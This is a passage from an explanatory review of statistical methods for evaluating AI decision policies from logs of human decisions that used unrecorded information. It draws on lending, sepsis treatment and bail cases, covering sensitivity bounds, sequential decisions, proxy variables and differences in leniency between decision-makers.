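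Defenders of sensitivity analysis can answer that assuming no hidden information is also an untested choice, since it sets Λ to exactly 1. Analysts can also avoid choosing a value by reporting the Λ at which the conclusion changes, which is 1.39 for the lender. People who know how the officers work can then argue about whether the officers' interviews were that influential. Jin and colleagues similarly recommend showing results for a range of values.

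The value of Λ at which a conclusion changes depends partly on the method's precision. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, the direct comparison could establish which of two policies found more of the true positive cases at values of Λ up to 2.3, while subtracting separate ranges worked only up to 1.4. The direct comparison does not make a high Λ less likely, but its conclusion can hold under more hidden influence.

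### Limiting outcomes instead of decisions

Rambachan and colleagues object that Λ concerns how hidden information swayed decisions other people made years ago, which is hard to think about. Several people may have been involved in each outcome. For example, a loan exists only if the bank offered it and the applicant accepted, and a researcher who understands the bank's decisions may know little about the applicant's.

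For each kind of file x, the analyst can set a lowest and highest value for δ(x), the gap in outcome rates between refused and approved applicants. Setting the gap to zero gives the standard estimates, and allowing every possible value gives the worst-case bounds. Any result between these extremes depends on an assumption about the gap that the analyst has to state.

One version limits the ratio of the default rate among refused applicants to the rate among approved applicants with the same file. A lender might assume that this ratio is between 1 and 1.3. In the example, this puts the default rate for refused applicants between 18% and 23.4%, so the AI's extra loans would be profitable. The true ratio is 42% to 18%, or 2.33. The case for the AI fails when the upper limit reaches 1.39, the same number as before, because a given Λ implies that refused applicants default at most Λ times as often.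 The assumption is now about default rates, which credit staff deal with every day, but the lender still cannot confirm it from the log.

Another version uses a proxy, a related outcome that the analyst can see for everyone. Refused applicants may have credit cards elsewhere, and credit records show whether they defaulted on those. Suppose 40% of them did, and that card and loan outcomes matched for 90% of approved borrowers. If they would also match for 90% of refused applicants, between 30% and 50% of the refused would default on a loan. Even 30% is above the break-even rate of 25%, so the AI's extra loans would lose money. But the 90% may not hold for refused applicants, for example if the officer refused them because they planned to borrow far more than their card limit.

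The limits can also come from differences between lenient and strict decision-makers. Wherever the limits come from, Rambachan and colleagues calculate the bounds using estimators with doubly robust corrections. They call the point at which a finding disappears its breakdown level, and illustrate this with personal-loan applications at an Australian bank.

### Averaging over possible strengths

Jung and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to estimate which results are likely, whereas bounds don't distinguish between values inside the range. Their method starts with a judgment about how strong the effects of hidden information are likely to be, then updates it with the data. Their model gives each defendant a hidden trait that may affect both the judge's decision and the chance of missing court, and it produces a range of likely results for each proposed policy.

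They applied it to 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences from a large US city. Judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants failed to appear in court. For policies that would release nearly everyone, the standard estimate lay below the band, as expected if the defendants judges did not release were riskier than their files suggested. The bands widened as policies moved further from what judges had done. Even so, some policies appeared to release more people than the judges did, with fewer of them missing court.

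To test the method, the researchers simulated outcomes for every defendant under both decisions, then hid most of the recorded facts from the analysis. The bands contained the true results whether the analysis kept only age, age and gender, or age, gender and the number of earlier missed court dates. They were narrower when less information was hidden. An older method allowed for a hidden trait that could double or triple the odds of both bail and a missed hearing. Its bands often failed to contain the true results and stayed about the same width however much information was hidden.

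The test favoured the Bayesian method in one respect, because the researchers generated the decisions and outcomes with logistic regression and then analysed them with models of a similar form. With real records, the results depend more on the starting judgments, which must supply whatever information the log lacks. A band that looks like an ordinary margin of error may not show how much it depends on those judgments.

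### Designing policies and risk scores that allow for hidden information

Recent work uses the same limits to design an AI as well as to evaluate one. Jin and colleagues choose the policy that does best in the worst case for a given Λ, and they compare two ways of defining the worst case. In the job-training example, under a *welfare* rule, people get training if their lowest plausible earnings with it exceed their lowest plausible earnings without it. Under an *improvement* rule, they get training only if that lowest figure with training exceeds their highest plausible earnings without it.

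For the lender, the two rules give the same decisions because a refusal always earns zero. Both approve everyone when Λ is below 1.39 and refuse everyone when it is above. Refusing everyone still earns 140 less than the officer does. The improvement rule can also measure gains against an existing policy, but in Jin and colleagues' formula that policy must depend only on recorded facts. The guarantee therefore does not show that the AI would do better than a person who knows facts that were not recorded.

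Jin and colleagues simulated a case in which the true Λ was about 4.5. A method that ignored hidden information treated 95% of people. The improvement rule performed best when the researchers assumed a Λ of about 2.7, which was below the true value. It did better than the welfare rule when the assumed value was too low and worse when it was too high, so the better choice depended on the true Λ, which an analyst would not know. In the real job-training data, the standard method recommended training nearly everybody, while the robust rules recommended it for people with more education and lower past earnings. We can't tell which recommendation was better because the data don't include the true effect for each person.

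Risk scores face a similar problem. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, consider agencies that decide who gets housing support. A caseworker may learn in conversation that someone faces domestic violence, give that person priority and never record the reason. A score trained on people who got no help will then underestimate the risk for others who face domestic violence. The researchers train the score against the least favourable set of weights that Λ allows, and require the weighted cases to match the recorded characteristics of the whole population.

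They also assume "historical rationality", meaning that hidden information on average helped people direct support to those at greater risk. In the loan example, the equivalent would be that refused applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones with the same file. With a Λ of 4, this lowers the top of the range for the AI's effect on profit from +410 to +140 and leaves the bottom at −940. Replay's prediction becomes the lender's best case. The assumption would be wrong for the officer who mistakes smooth talk for reliability.

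Edmonds and colleagues tested their method on 15 public datasets, simulating decisions that depended partly on the outcome. It reduced calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual risk, by up to 28.9% compared with a doubly robust method. The simulated decision-makers favoured people at greater risk, as the extra assumption requires. Setting Λ too high or too low increased calibration error. When there was no hidden information, the error was 0.061 with ordinary weighting and between 0.074 and 0.117 with the robust method, depending on Λ. When hidden information was strongest, the error was 0.211 with the lowest Λ and 0.167 with the highest. Even then, the scores ranked people much less accurately than a model that could see every outcome.

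We can sometimes find an improvement without assuming any limit on hidden information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a method for finding a replacement for an existing algorithm that makes fewer errors in each of two groups, without widening the gap between the groups' approval rates. The method assumes that the existing algorithm was right in every case where the outcome is missing. If a replacement still makes fewer errors in both groups, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were, and the method calculates the smallest improvement that is guaranteed.

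The result covers replacing one algorithm with another when both use only recorded facts. Applying the same test to a loan officer means assuming that every applicant the officer refused would have defaulted. Under that assumption, an AI loses money on any of them it approves, so it has to make up the loss by refusing enough of the applicants who defaulted after the officer approved them.

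## What changes when decisions come in sequence?

A loan officer decides on an application once, but a doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may adjust fluids and drugs every few hours for days. Each adjustment changes the situation for the next decision. If an AI gave a patient more fluid in the morning than the doctors did, the patient's condition would be different by the afternoon, but the log shows only what happened after the doctors' own choices. At every step, the doctors may also have used information that isn't in the log.

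### Markov decision processes with hidden information

Researchers usually model a sequence of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the case is in some state (what the record shows), someone takes an action, a reward follows, and the case moves to a new state. "Markov" means the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the case got there.

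*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) defines a confounded Markov decision process as one in which, at each step, the environment draws a hidden factor, the human acts after seeing both the state and that factor, and the factor also influences the reward and the next state. The AI policy has access only to the state.

The video game Pong illustrates the danger. A skilled program tends to hit the ball to the centre only when its opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it. Centre shots therefore look better than they are to a learner that cannot see the opponent. Standard learning methods trained on such games failed to find an effective way to play.

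Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, separate two problems. The first is that the log gives the wrong probabilities for each next state, because the patients who got an action differed from those who did not in ways the log doesn't record. The second is that, even with the right probabilities, the current record might not be enough to act on, because earlier records could hold clues about the hidden factor. They remove the second problem by assuming that hidden information is "memoryless", meaning that it arises afresh at each step and depends only on the current recorded state. A doctor's impression of how a patient looks this morning might fit, but an undiagnosed heart condition would not, because the patient will still have it tomorrow. An analyst can partly check the assumption by testing whether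 earlier records improve predictions of the next state, which they should not do if it holds.

### How small influences compound

Importance weighting multiplies the weights of all the steps in a sequence. If hidden information can change each step's weight by a factor of 1.2, it can change the weight of a 20-step history by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Suppose we estimate from the log that 80% of patients would survive under the AI. Dividing by 38 gives a lower bound of about 2%, which is too low to be useful.

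*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the error grows this fast. In a numerical version, half of all patients have a hidden trait that guarantees recovery, the other half never recover, and the treatment does nothing. At each step, doctors treat patients with the trait 54.5% of the time and the others 45.5%. Among patients treated at every step, the ratio of those who recover to those who don't therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 with each step.

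| Treatments in a row | Patients with the trait for each one without | Apparent recovery rate if always treated | Patients with this history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 71% | 1 in 30 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 86% | 1 in 740 |
| 20 | 38 | 97% | 1 in 360,000 |

The true recovery rate is 50% in every row. After 20 steps, a worthless treatment appears to save nearly everyone, and never treating appears to save only 3%.

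The trait in this example is permanent, so it tilts every decision about a patient the same way. Memoryless hidden information can do less damage. In a simple linear model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that if disturbances to a patient's state fade over time, the gap between the standard estimate and the worst case grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If the disturbances persist at full size, the gap can grow with the square of the number of steps, and if they grow, it can grow exponentially. The gap grows only with the logarithm of Λ, the cap on how far hidden information may shift the odds of a decision, so in this model a long sequence is a bigger obstacle than strong hidden information at each step.

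### When only one decision uses hidden information

Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden information directly affects only one decision, at a known step. For example, a senior doctor might use unrecorded impressions to decide whether a new patient needs antibiotics, and the team then follows protocols based on recorded measurements. At a bank, staff might screen new clients for fraud and leave later decisions to software.

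Their cap, Γ (gamma), limits how far the odds of an action may differ between any two patients with the same record, whereas Λ limits how far each patient's odds may differ from the average for that record. In the table's example, Λ is 1.2 and Γ is 1.2², or 1.44.

Suppose doctors gave antibiotics to half of the patients with a certain record, and 80% of those treated survived. The analyst wants to know what share would survive if everyone got antibiotics. The log records this for the treated half. For the other half, a Γ of 2 means the odds of surviving with antibiotics could be as low as 2 to 1 (a 67% survival rate) instead of 4 to 1. The lower bound for everyone is the average of 80% and 67%, or about 73%. A naive bound that divides the whole estimate by Γ gives only 40%.

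When there are many kinds of record, the analyst fits a model that penalises predictions above the actual outcome Γ times as heavily as predictions below it. This pulls its predictions towards the bad outcomes. Decisions before and after the affected one get ordinary importance weights.

The researchers tested the method on a sepsis simulator with up to five steps. They compared policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Giving antibiotics was better, but standard estimates exaggerated the benefit. When the simulated doctors' hidden information had a true Γ of 5, the new bounds showed that antibiotics were better at any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the naive bounds showed this only up to 1.75.

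They also simulated speech therapy for children with autism, where hidden information affected the second of two decisions. Standard estimates favoured starting with a therapist and adding a speech-generating device for slow responders, although using the device throughout worked better. With Γ at 2, the new lower bound showed that hidden information could account for the whole apparent advantage. In a second version, where the therapist-first plan really was better, the method could confirm this for Γ up to 4.2.

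These are good results for the method, but the simulators guaranteed its main assumption. In a real hospital, the doctor who chose the antibiotics may keep noticing things that nobody records. Namkoong and colleagues point out that the test is still useful there as a first check, because a conclusion that fails when hidden information affects one step will also fail when it affects several. Passing the test proves much less. Beyond about ten steps, too few logged histories matched the policies they were evaluating. They also left open the case where hidden information affects two to five decisions, because the search for the worst case then involves products of several unknown quantities, which their technique can't handle.

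### Carrying the worst case backwards

Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow hidden information at every step, provided that it is memoryless. They adapt fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards from the last decision and averages over what happened next in the log. Their robust version replaces each average with

α × (average outcome) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes)

where α = μ + (1 − μ)/Λ, and μ is again the share of cases with that record in which the humans took the action. For the lender with 1,000 identical files, μ is 0.5 and the true Λ is 4, so α is 0.625. The average loan earned 0.28, and the worst fifth of loans, nine-tenths of them defaults, earned −2.6 on average. The formula gives −0.80 per applicant, or −800 in total, which is 940 below the officer's 140 and matches the worst case for a single decision. In a sequence, each pessimistic value feeds into the step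 before it, so the pessimism accumulates.

They illustrated the method on real sepsis records, over 11 steps, scoring death as −1 and leaving hospital as +1. The policy chosen by the standard method looked clearly beneficial for most patients. At Λ = 2, its worst-case average fell slightly below zero, so the records could not rule out that it did more harm than good. At Λ = 3, even the policy designed for the worst case had mostly negative values.

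Li and colleagues set no cap. Whenever the human took a different action from the one being evaluated, their method assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. In twelve Atari games with part of the screen masked, programs trained this way played better than those trained with the standard method, which the researchers could confirm by letting the programs play. In medicine, the worst next state is death. If doctors chose the same action as the AI 80% of the time at each of ten steps, this approach could guarantee survival for at most 0.8¹⁰ of patients, or about 11%, even if every patient in the log survived.

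### Stand-in measurements

Proximal methods are designed to produce a single estimate instead of a range. They use two recorded stand-ins for the hidden information, one related to the decision and one related to the outcome.

Suppose the lender later obtains two more facts about all 1,000 applicants. Former landlords gave good references to 80% of the steady applicants and 20% of the shaky ones. Phone bills are paid on time by 80% of the steady applicants and 40% of the shaky ones. The lender still can't see who is steady. Among approved borrowers with a good reference, about 78% pay their phone bills on time and 88% repaid the loan. Among those without one, the figures are 60% and 70%. In both groups, the repayment rate is 10 points above the phone-bill rate. Since 60% of all applicants pay their phone bills on time, the lender can add 10 points and correctly infer that 70% would repay.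 If it instead added both facts to the files and used outcome modelling, it would estimate about 78%, which is still above the break-even rate of 75%.

The 10-point rule comes from what statisticians call a bridge function. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) defines it as a function h that satisfies

E[Y − h(A, W, X) | A, Z, X] = 0

Here Y is the outcome (repayment), A the action, X the file, W the outcome stand-in (phone bills) and Z the decision stand-in (the reference). Averaging h over all applicants gives the repayment rate if the lender approved everyone. In the example, h equals 1.1 for people who pay their phone bills on time and 0.1 for everyone else, so it is not a forecast for any one person.

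The method works only if the stand-ins meet strict conditions. The reference must be unrelated to repayment and phone bills except through steadiness, and getting a loan must not affect whether people pay their phone bills. The stand-ins must also reflect all the relevant variation in the hidden information, a condition called completeness. If landlords had praised steady and shaky applicants equally often, the two groups of borrowers would have looked the same, and the lender could not have worked out the rule. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object that nobody can verify completeness, and that estimation is statistically difficult even when it holds.

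In a sequence, earlier and later observations of the same case can sometimes serve as the stand-ins. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate one bridge for rewards and another for the next observation, and they rotate which part of the log each estimation stage uses so that less data is wasted. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) extends the approach to actions on a continuous scale, which would include drug doses. Both methods make better use of the available stand-ins, but they still require those stand-ins to be valid.

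### A previous action as an instrument

An instrument is something that changes the decision, is unrelated to the hidden information, and affects the outcome only through the decision, such as a lottery for places on a training programme. Several of the sequential methods that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reviews need an instrument at every step, and few hospitals or banks could supply that.

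For settings where a human and a machine take turns, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) propose using one side's previous action as the instrument for the other side's next action. Their paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information*, again assumes that hidden information is memoryless, so the previous action is unrelated to what the side that took it privately knows now. That action clearly influences the other side's response, but it may also affect the outcome directly, as when a chatbot's reply pleases or annoys a customer. The researchers therefore drop the third condition and instead restrict how the hidden information's effect on the action may relate to its effect on the outcome. This restriction is harder to judge from experience than the condition it replaces, and the journal version tests the method only in simulation.

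An organisation may have a partial instrument in one dataset and a partial stand-in in another. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines them, but requires further assumptions about which relationships stay the same across datasets.

### Information the log contains but the AI cannot use

Sometimes the log contains information that the AI won't have when it makes decisions. For example, a hospital's records might include patients' income, but the law might bar a treatment tool from using it. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this problem, known as run-time confounding, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*.

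Analysts often delete such variables from the log because the AI won't have them. This turns recorded information into hidden information and brings back the original error. Kim and colleagues instead use a different set of facts in each half of the importance weight:

π(a | x) / μ(a | x, u)

The AI's probability depends only on x, which it will have, while the humans' probability also depends on u, which the log contains. For a sequence, the analyst multiplies the ratios of these two probabilities across the steps. If the lender had recorded who was steady, this formula would give the correct loss of 200. Without that column, it would give the false profit of 280 again.

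Kim and colleagues built a doubly robust version and tested it on simulated histories of five decisions each. In the first test, the AI had 20 variables and lacked three that had influenced past decisions. As their influence grew, the method that deleted those three variables learned worse policies, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The new method's policies stayed close to those of an AI that had all the variables.

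The second test used a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with eight possible treatments. The researchers withheld a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers. This time the two methods learned about equally good policies, so deleting the variables did little harm. But having the subtype at the time of the decision raised the value of the learned policy by 6.05 points on average. None of the other five variables made a clear difference.

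The researchers also offer a procedure for deciding which missing variables are worth collecting. It chooses a variable using one part of the log and checks the gain on the other. Even when collecting the subtype cost nothing, the procedure chose it in only 58.7% of repetitions and chose nothing in 40.2%. Each repetition used 20,000 simulated patients, so a hospital with fewer records could easily miss a variable that matters.

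All of this assumes no hidden information, so it cannot correct for impressions that nobody wrote down. But an organisation could ask its staff to record their impressions for a few months before it evaluates an AI. It could then estimate how well the AI would do without those impressions, and how much they are worth. In the loan example, knowing which applicants are steady would raise the best AI's profit from zero to 300, or 0.30 per applicant. If interviews could reveal who is steady and cost less than 0.30 per applicant, the lender should keep paying for them.

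## Can differences between lenient and strict decision-makers fill the gap?

The lender with 1,000 identical files had only one loan officer, so nobody learned whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Most courts and banks have many people making the same kind of decision, and some of them say yes far more often than others. Suppose each application goes to whichever officer is on duty. A lenient officer will then approve some applicants whom a strict one would refuse, and the lender can see whether they repay. Researchers call this a natural experiment because chance assigns the cases, as in a randomized trial, but nobody planned it as one.

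### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a method called contraction, which starts from a lenient person's approvals and shrinks them to match a strict person's approval rate. Suppose two officers each handle 100 comparable applicants. The lenient officer approves 90, of whom 18 default, and the strict officer approves 70, of whom 12 default. To compare an AI with the strict officer, the analyst takes these steps:

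1. Take the lenient officer's 90 approved applicants, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Have the AI rank them by predicted risk.
3. Withdraw approval from the 20 riskiest, which leaves 70, the strict officer's number.
4. Count the defaults among those 70.

Of the 20 applicants the AI withdrew, 9 had defaulted, so 9 defaults remain. As before, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 3.

| | Approved | Defaults | Profit |
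|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| Strict officer | 70 | 12 | 22 |
| Lenient officer's approvals without the AI's 20 riskiest | 70 | 9 | 34 |

Every default in the last row really happened, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how a refused applicant would have behaved or choose a value of Λ. The officers may have used hidden information, but both had the same mix of applicants because applicants were assigned at random. A gap of three defaults could easily be luck with only 100 applicants per officer, but a gap of 300 with 10,000 applicants each could not.

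The method works only for approval rates up to the lenient officer's. It also measures the officer and the AI together, because the lenient officer refused 10 people after interviewing them and the AI then refused 20 more. An AI working alone would choose all 30 refusals itself. Suppose it would approve six of the officer's 10 refusals and, to stay at 70 approvals, refuse six more people the officer approved, one of whom defaulted. It would then have 64 approvals with 8 known defaults and six with unknown outcomes, so between 8 and 14 defaults in total. It would beat the strict officer only if at most three of those six people defaulted.

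### Whom do stricter judges jail?

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the same idea to study bail in New York City. Its data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges had released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

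New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will not return to court. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. In their New York results, "crime" means a missed court date unless they specify otherwise.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged these defendants, or they may have known the risk and thought it didn't justify jail. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers compared lenient judges with stricter ones. If judges rank defendants correctly and differ only in how much risk they accept, a strict judge should jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release.

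This comparison requires the judges to have similar cases. In New York, the judge who hears a case depends on who is working that day. The researchers compared judges only within the same courthouse, year, month and day of the week. They used the 577 groups that had at least five judges. These groups averaged 909 cases and about 13 judges. Within the groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not appear to vary systematically with the judge's leniency.

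The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower for the next fifth and 22.3 points lower for the strictest. The second group could have drawn all its additional detainees from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only 33.2% of them came from that group. The rest were spread across all lower levels of predicted risk.

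The researchers then applied contraction. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing some of them, starting with those at highest risk according to the model.

| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra share of defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth: judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model, jailing as many | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
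| Model, matching the judges' fall | 2.8 points | 9.9% |
| All four stricter fifths, on average: judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Model, jailing as many | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
| Model, matching the judges' fall | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

The stricter judges did better than jailing people at random, but the model could have achieved the same fall in missed court dates with about half as many extra detainees. Hidden information may have distorted the model's training, which used only released defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such distortion would worsen the model's ranking of defendants and so understate its advantage.

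The results might still depend partly on the lenient judges, who had already detained 17.1% of defendants before the model began. If those judges were unusually good at spotting risks that were not in the files, the people they released would be less likely to miss court than people with similar files released by other judges. A model trained only on the lenient judges' releases would then predict too few missed court dates among defendants released by other judges. The researchers trained such a model, and its predictions matched the outcomes for defendants released by every stricter group of judges.

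This is reassuring but not conclusive, because two effects could cancel out. Stricter judges who used hidden information well would also have released safer people than the files suggested, because they had detained more of the dangerous ones. That would partly hide the lenient judges' greater skill.

The researchers also tested whether judges use hidden information well. The same judge's release rate often varies between courts and months, and they reasoned that if judges used such information well, people released where the rate was higher should miss court less often than their files suggest. But among defendants with the same predicted risk, a release rate 10 points higher went with a missed-court rate 0.12 points higher, a difference no larger than the standard error.

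### Releasing people whom judges jailed

Contraction can only simulate jailing more people. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated two policies that a court might adopt, and evaluating each one requires different evidence.

Under the first policy, the court warns a judge who is about to release someone whose predicted risk is above a chosen threshold. If the judge always obeys, the only change is that some released defendants go to jail instead. The log already records which of them missed court, so the simulation doesn't need random assignment or guesses about missing outcomes. Jailing an extra 1% of all defendants this way would cut missed court dates by nearly 5%, compared with about 1.4% if the same number of released defendants were chosen at random. With a threshold of 39.7% predicted risk, the court would jail an extra 2.9% of defendants and have 11.8% fewer missed court dates.

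Under the second policy, which the researchers call re-ranking, the model makes every decision and releases some people whom judges jailed. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved, so the researchers imputed their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. This is the outcome modelling that went wrong for the lender. To keep the model from benefiting from its own errors, they trained it on 40% of the working data, imputed outcomes using another 40%, and tested the policy on the remaining 20%.

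The study was published in 2018. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), gives the study's main results as up to 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same share of defendants in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with the same rate of missed court dates. In the working paper, the second option reduces the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%. The model also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases.

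These figures assume that judges follow every recommendation, and a randomized bail trial in Wisconsin confirmed that real judges don't. The figures also depend on imputation, and Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with gang tattoos. Suppose judges can see the tattoos, the files don't mention them, and judges never release a young defendant who has one. The imputed outcomes for jailed young defendants would then come entirely from those without tattoos, and a model that released all young defendants would look much safer than it is.

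The researchers offer two replies. First, they break re-ranking into a series of swaps. In each swap, the model jails a risky defendant whom a judge released and releases a safer one whom a judge jailed. Most of the gain comes from the jailing half of the swaps, where the outcomes are known. Late in the process, the model releases people of above-average risk, because the gain from jailing the riskiest defendants still outweighs the harm from those releases.

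Second, they assume that the imputed outcomes are too optimistic and test how much this matters. Suppose the most lenient judges release 60% of defendants at a certain predicted risk. The researchers take the predicted risk as correct for up to 60% of defendants at that level. For the rest, they set the true risk to

min{1, α × predicted risk}

If α is 1, this is ordinary imputation. If α is infinite, everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed is assumed to miss court. In that case, re-ranking keeps 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing. Applied to the main estimates above, these percentages give about 14% fewer missed court dates or about 19% fewer people in jail.

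That is strong evidence that some improvement was possible in New York. But this worst case is milder than the lender's, which allowed every refused applicant to default. The pessimistic assumption here covers only the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. When stricter judges jailed someone whom a lenient judge would have released, the researchers still treated that person as average among defendants with similar files. The worst case therefore relies on random assignment and on judges of different leniency having similar skill.

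Judges may also care about more than missed court dates. The simulated policy would cut re-arrests among released defendants by 11.1% and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, though the model was not trained to predict either. Racial and ethnic minorities would make up about the same share of people in jail, at 90.1% instead of 88.9%. The simulated gains were smaller in a second dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where the model predicted both missed court dates and re-arrests. Crime would fall by 18.8% with the same release rate, or jailing would fall by 24.5% with the same crime rate.

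### Leniency as an instrument

Economists had used differences in leniency between judges for years before anyone used them to evaluate an AI. They treat leniency as an instrumental variable, much like a lottery for places on a training programme.

*Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson 2016) studies 331,615 criminal cases in Philadelphia, where eight magistrates set bail. For each defendant, the instrument is the share of *other* defendants whom the same magistrate detained. Leaving out the defendant's own case keeps that person's circumstances from influencing the measure. Someone charged with shoplifting was 30 percentage points more likely to be detained by the magistrate strictest on shoplifting than by the most lenient one. The magistrates made no other decisions in the case, so their leniency could hardly affect the verdict except through detention. Another draft of *Distortion of Justice*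 estimates that detention before trial raised the chance of a conviction by 6.2 percentage points, compared with an average conviction rate of 49%.

A lender can use the same reasoning to learn about applicants on whom its officers disagree. In the contraction example, the lenient officer made 20 more loans than the strict one and had 6 more defaults. The estimated default rate for the additional loans is

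(18 − 12) / (90 − 70) = 30%

Lending breaks even at a default rate of 25%, so the lenient officer seems to be lending to people the bank should refuse.

This interpretation requires that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer approves, a condition economists call monotonicity. Sithole's *Multi Margin Selection in Leniency Designs* describes the standard approach as placing all decision-makers on a single scale from strict to lenient.

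Suppose instead that the strict officer would approve five people whom the lenient one would refuse, and that all five would repay. To reach the same totals, the lenient officer must approve 25 people whom the strict one would refuse, and 6 of them must default. The difference is still 20 loans and 6 defaults, so the formula gives 30%, but that isn't the default rate of any group of applicants. Only 24% of the 25 people default, and lending to them is slightly profitable.

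Decision-makers may well rank cases differently from one another. One magistrate might be lenient on shoplifting and strict on robbery, while a colleague is the reverse. Stevenson allows for this by letting each magistrate's leniency vary over time and with the offence and the defendant's criminal history, race and gender. This accounts for differences in how magistrates respond to recorded facts, but two magistrates could still react differently to a defendant's manner in court.

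In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues found no level of predicted risk at which a stricter group of judges released more people than a more lenient group. This is consistent with judges ranking people in the same order, though grouping judges into fifths could hide disagreements between individual judges, and the check covers only information recorded in the files. Contraction does not require judges to share a ranking. It compares total defaults or missed court dates in two comparable sets of cases, and those totals are correct whichever people each judge would have chosen.

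### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

An AI might approve people whom even the most lenient officer refuses. A lender's records contain no outcomes for such applicants, but differences in leniency can still narrow the range of possible defaults. Suppose the lender wants to estimate how many of 100 applicants would default if it approved them all. From the strict officer's records, the number could be anywhere from 12 to 42, because 30 outcomes are missing. From the lenient officer's records, it could only be from 18 to 28. If both officers receive comparable applicants, the narrower range applies to both groups, without any assumption about how either officer decides.

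The analyst can extend the trend to get a single number. The default rate is 17.1% for the officer who approves 70% of applicants and 20% for the officer who approves 90%. A straight line through those two points reaches 21.4% at an approval rate of 100%.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used differences in leniency among 268 judges to fill this gap in 595,186 New York bail cases. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who receives a random share of cases and releases nearly everybody. The misconduct rate among the people this judge released would almost equal the rate among all defendants. No such judge exists, so they plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extend the curve to a release rate of 100%. They estimate that 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants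 would miss court or be arrested again if judges released everyone.

Arnold and colleagues used these figures to test whether an algorithm treats equally risky defendants differently by race. At the city's actual release rate of 73%, their algorithm would release White defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. An estimate made only from released defendants was 1.2 points lower, and they conclude that selective labels caused little bias in that estimate.

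That conclusion is about the racial gap and may not hold for predictions of risk. If the released defendants of both races were safer than the jailed ones, much of the error could cancel out when the researchers compared the two groups. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, a later study of New York bail, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used extrapolation to correct the prediction model itself. The new model, which they also adjusted to remove the racial gap, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than that of a conventional model trained on released defendants. They attribute the greater accuracy to the correction for missing outcomes. Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved, so the 12.1% figure also depends on the extrapolation.

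According to the 2024 study, the method doesn't need judges to order cases consistently. As a judge's release rate approaches 100%, fewer people are left to detain, so how the judge chooses them matters less. But the method does need judges who release almost everyone, because the further the analyst has to extend the curve, the more the answer depends on the curve's assumed shape. The lender's straight line implies that about 3.4 of the 10 people whom the lenient officer refused would default. If those 10 were the most obvious bad risks and 9 of them would default, the true default rate for all applicants would be 27%.

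### When decision-makers differ in skill

Two judges can release the same share of defendants and still choose very different people. To measure skill separately from leniency, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people will do about as well as the algorithm does when it also releases more. A judge who does better or worse than that must be choosing different people. Using this comparison, they found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while a few did better. The sample had only 62 judges, but they clearly differed in ability.

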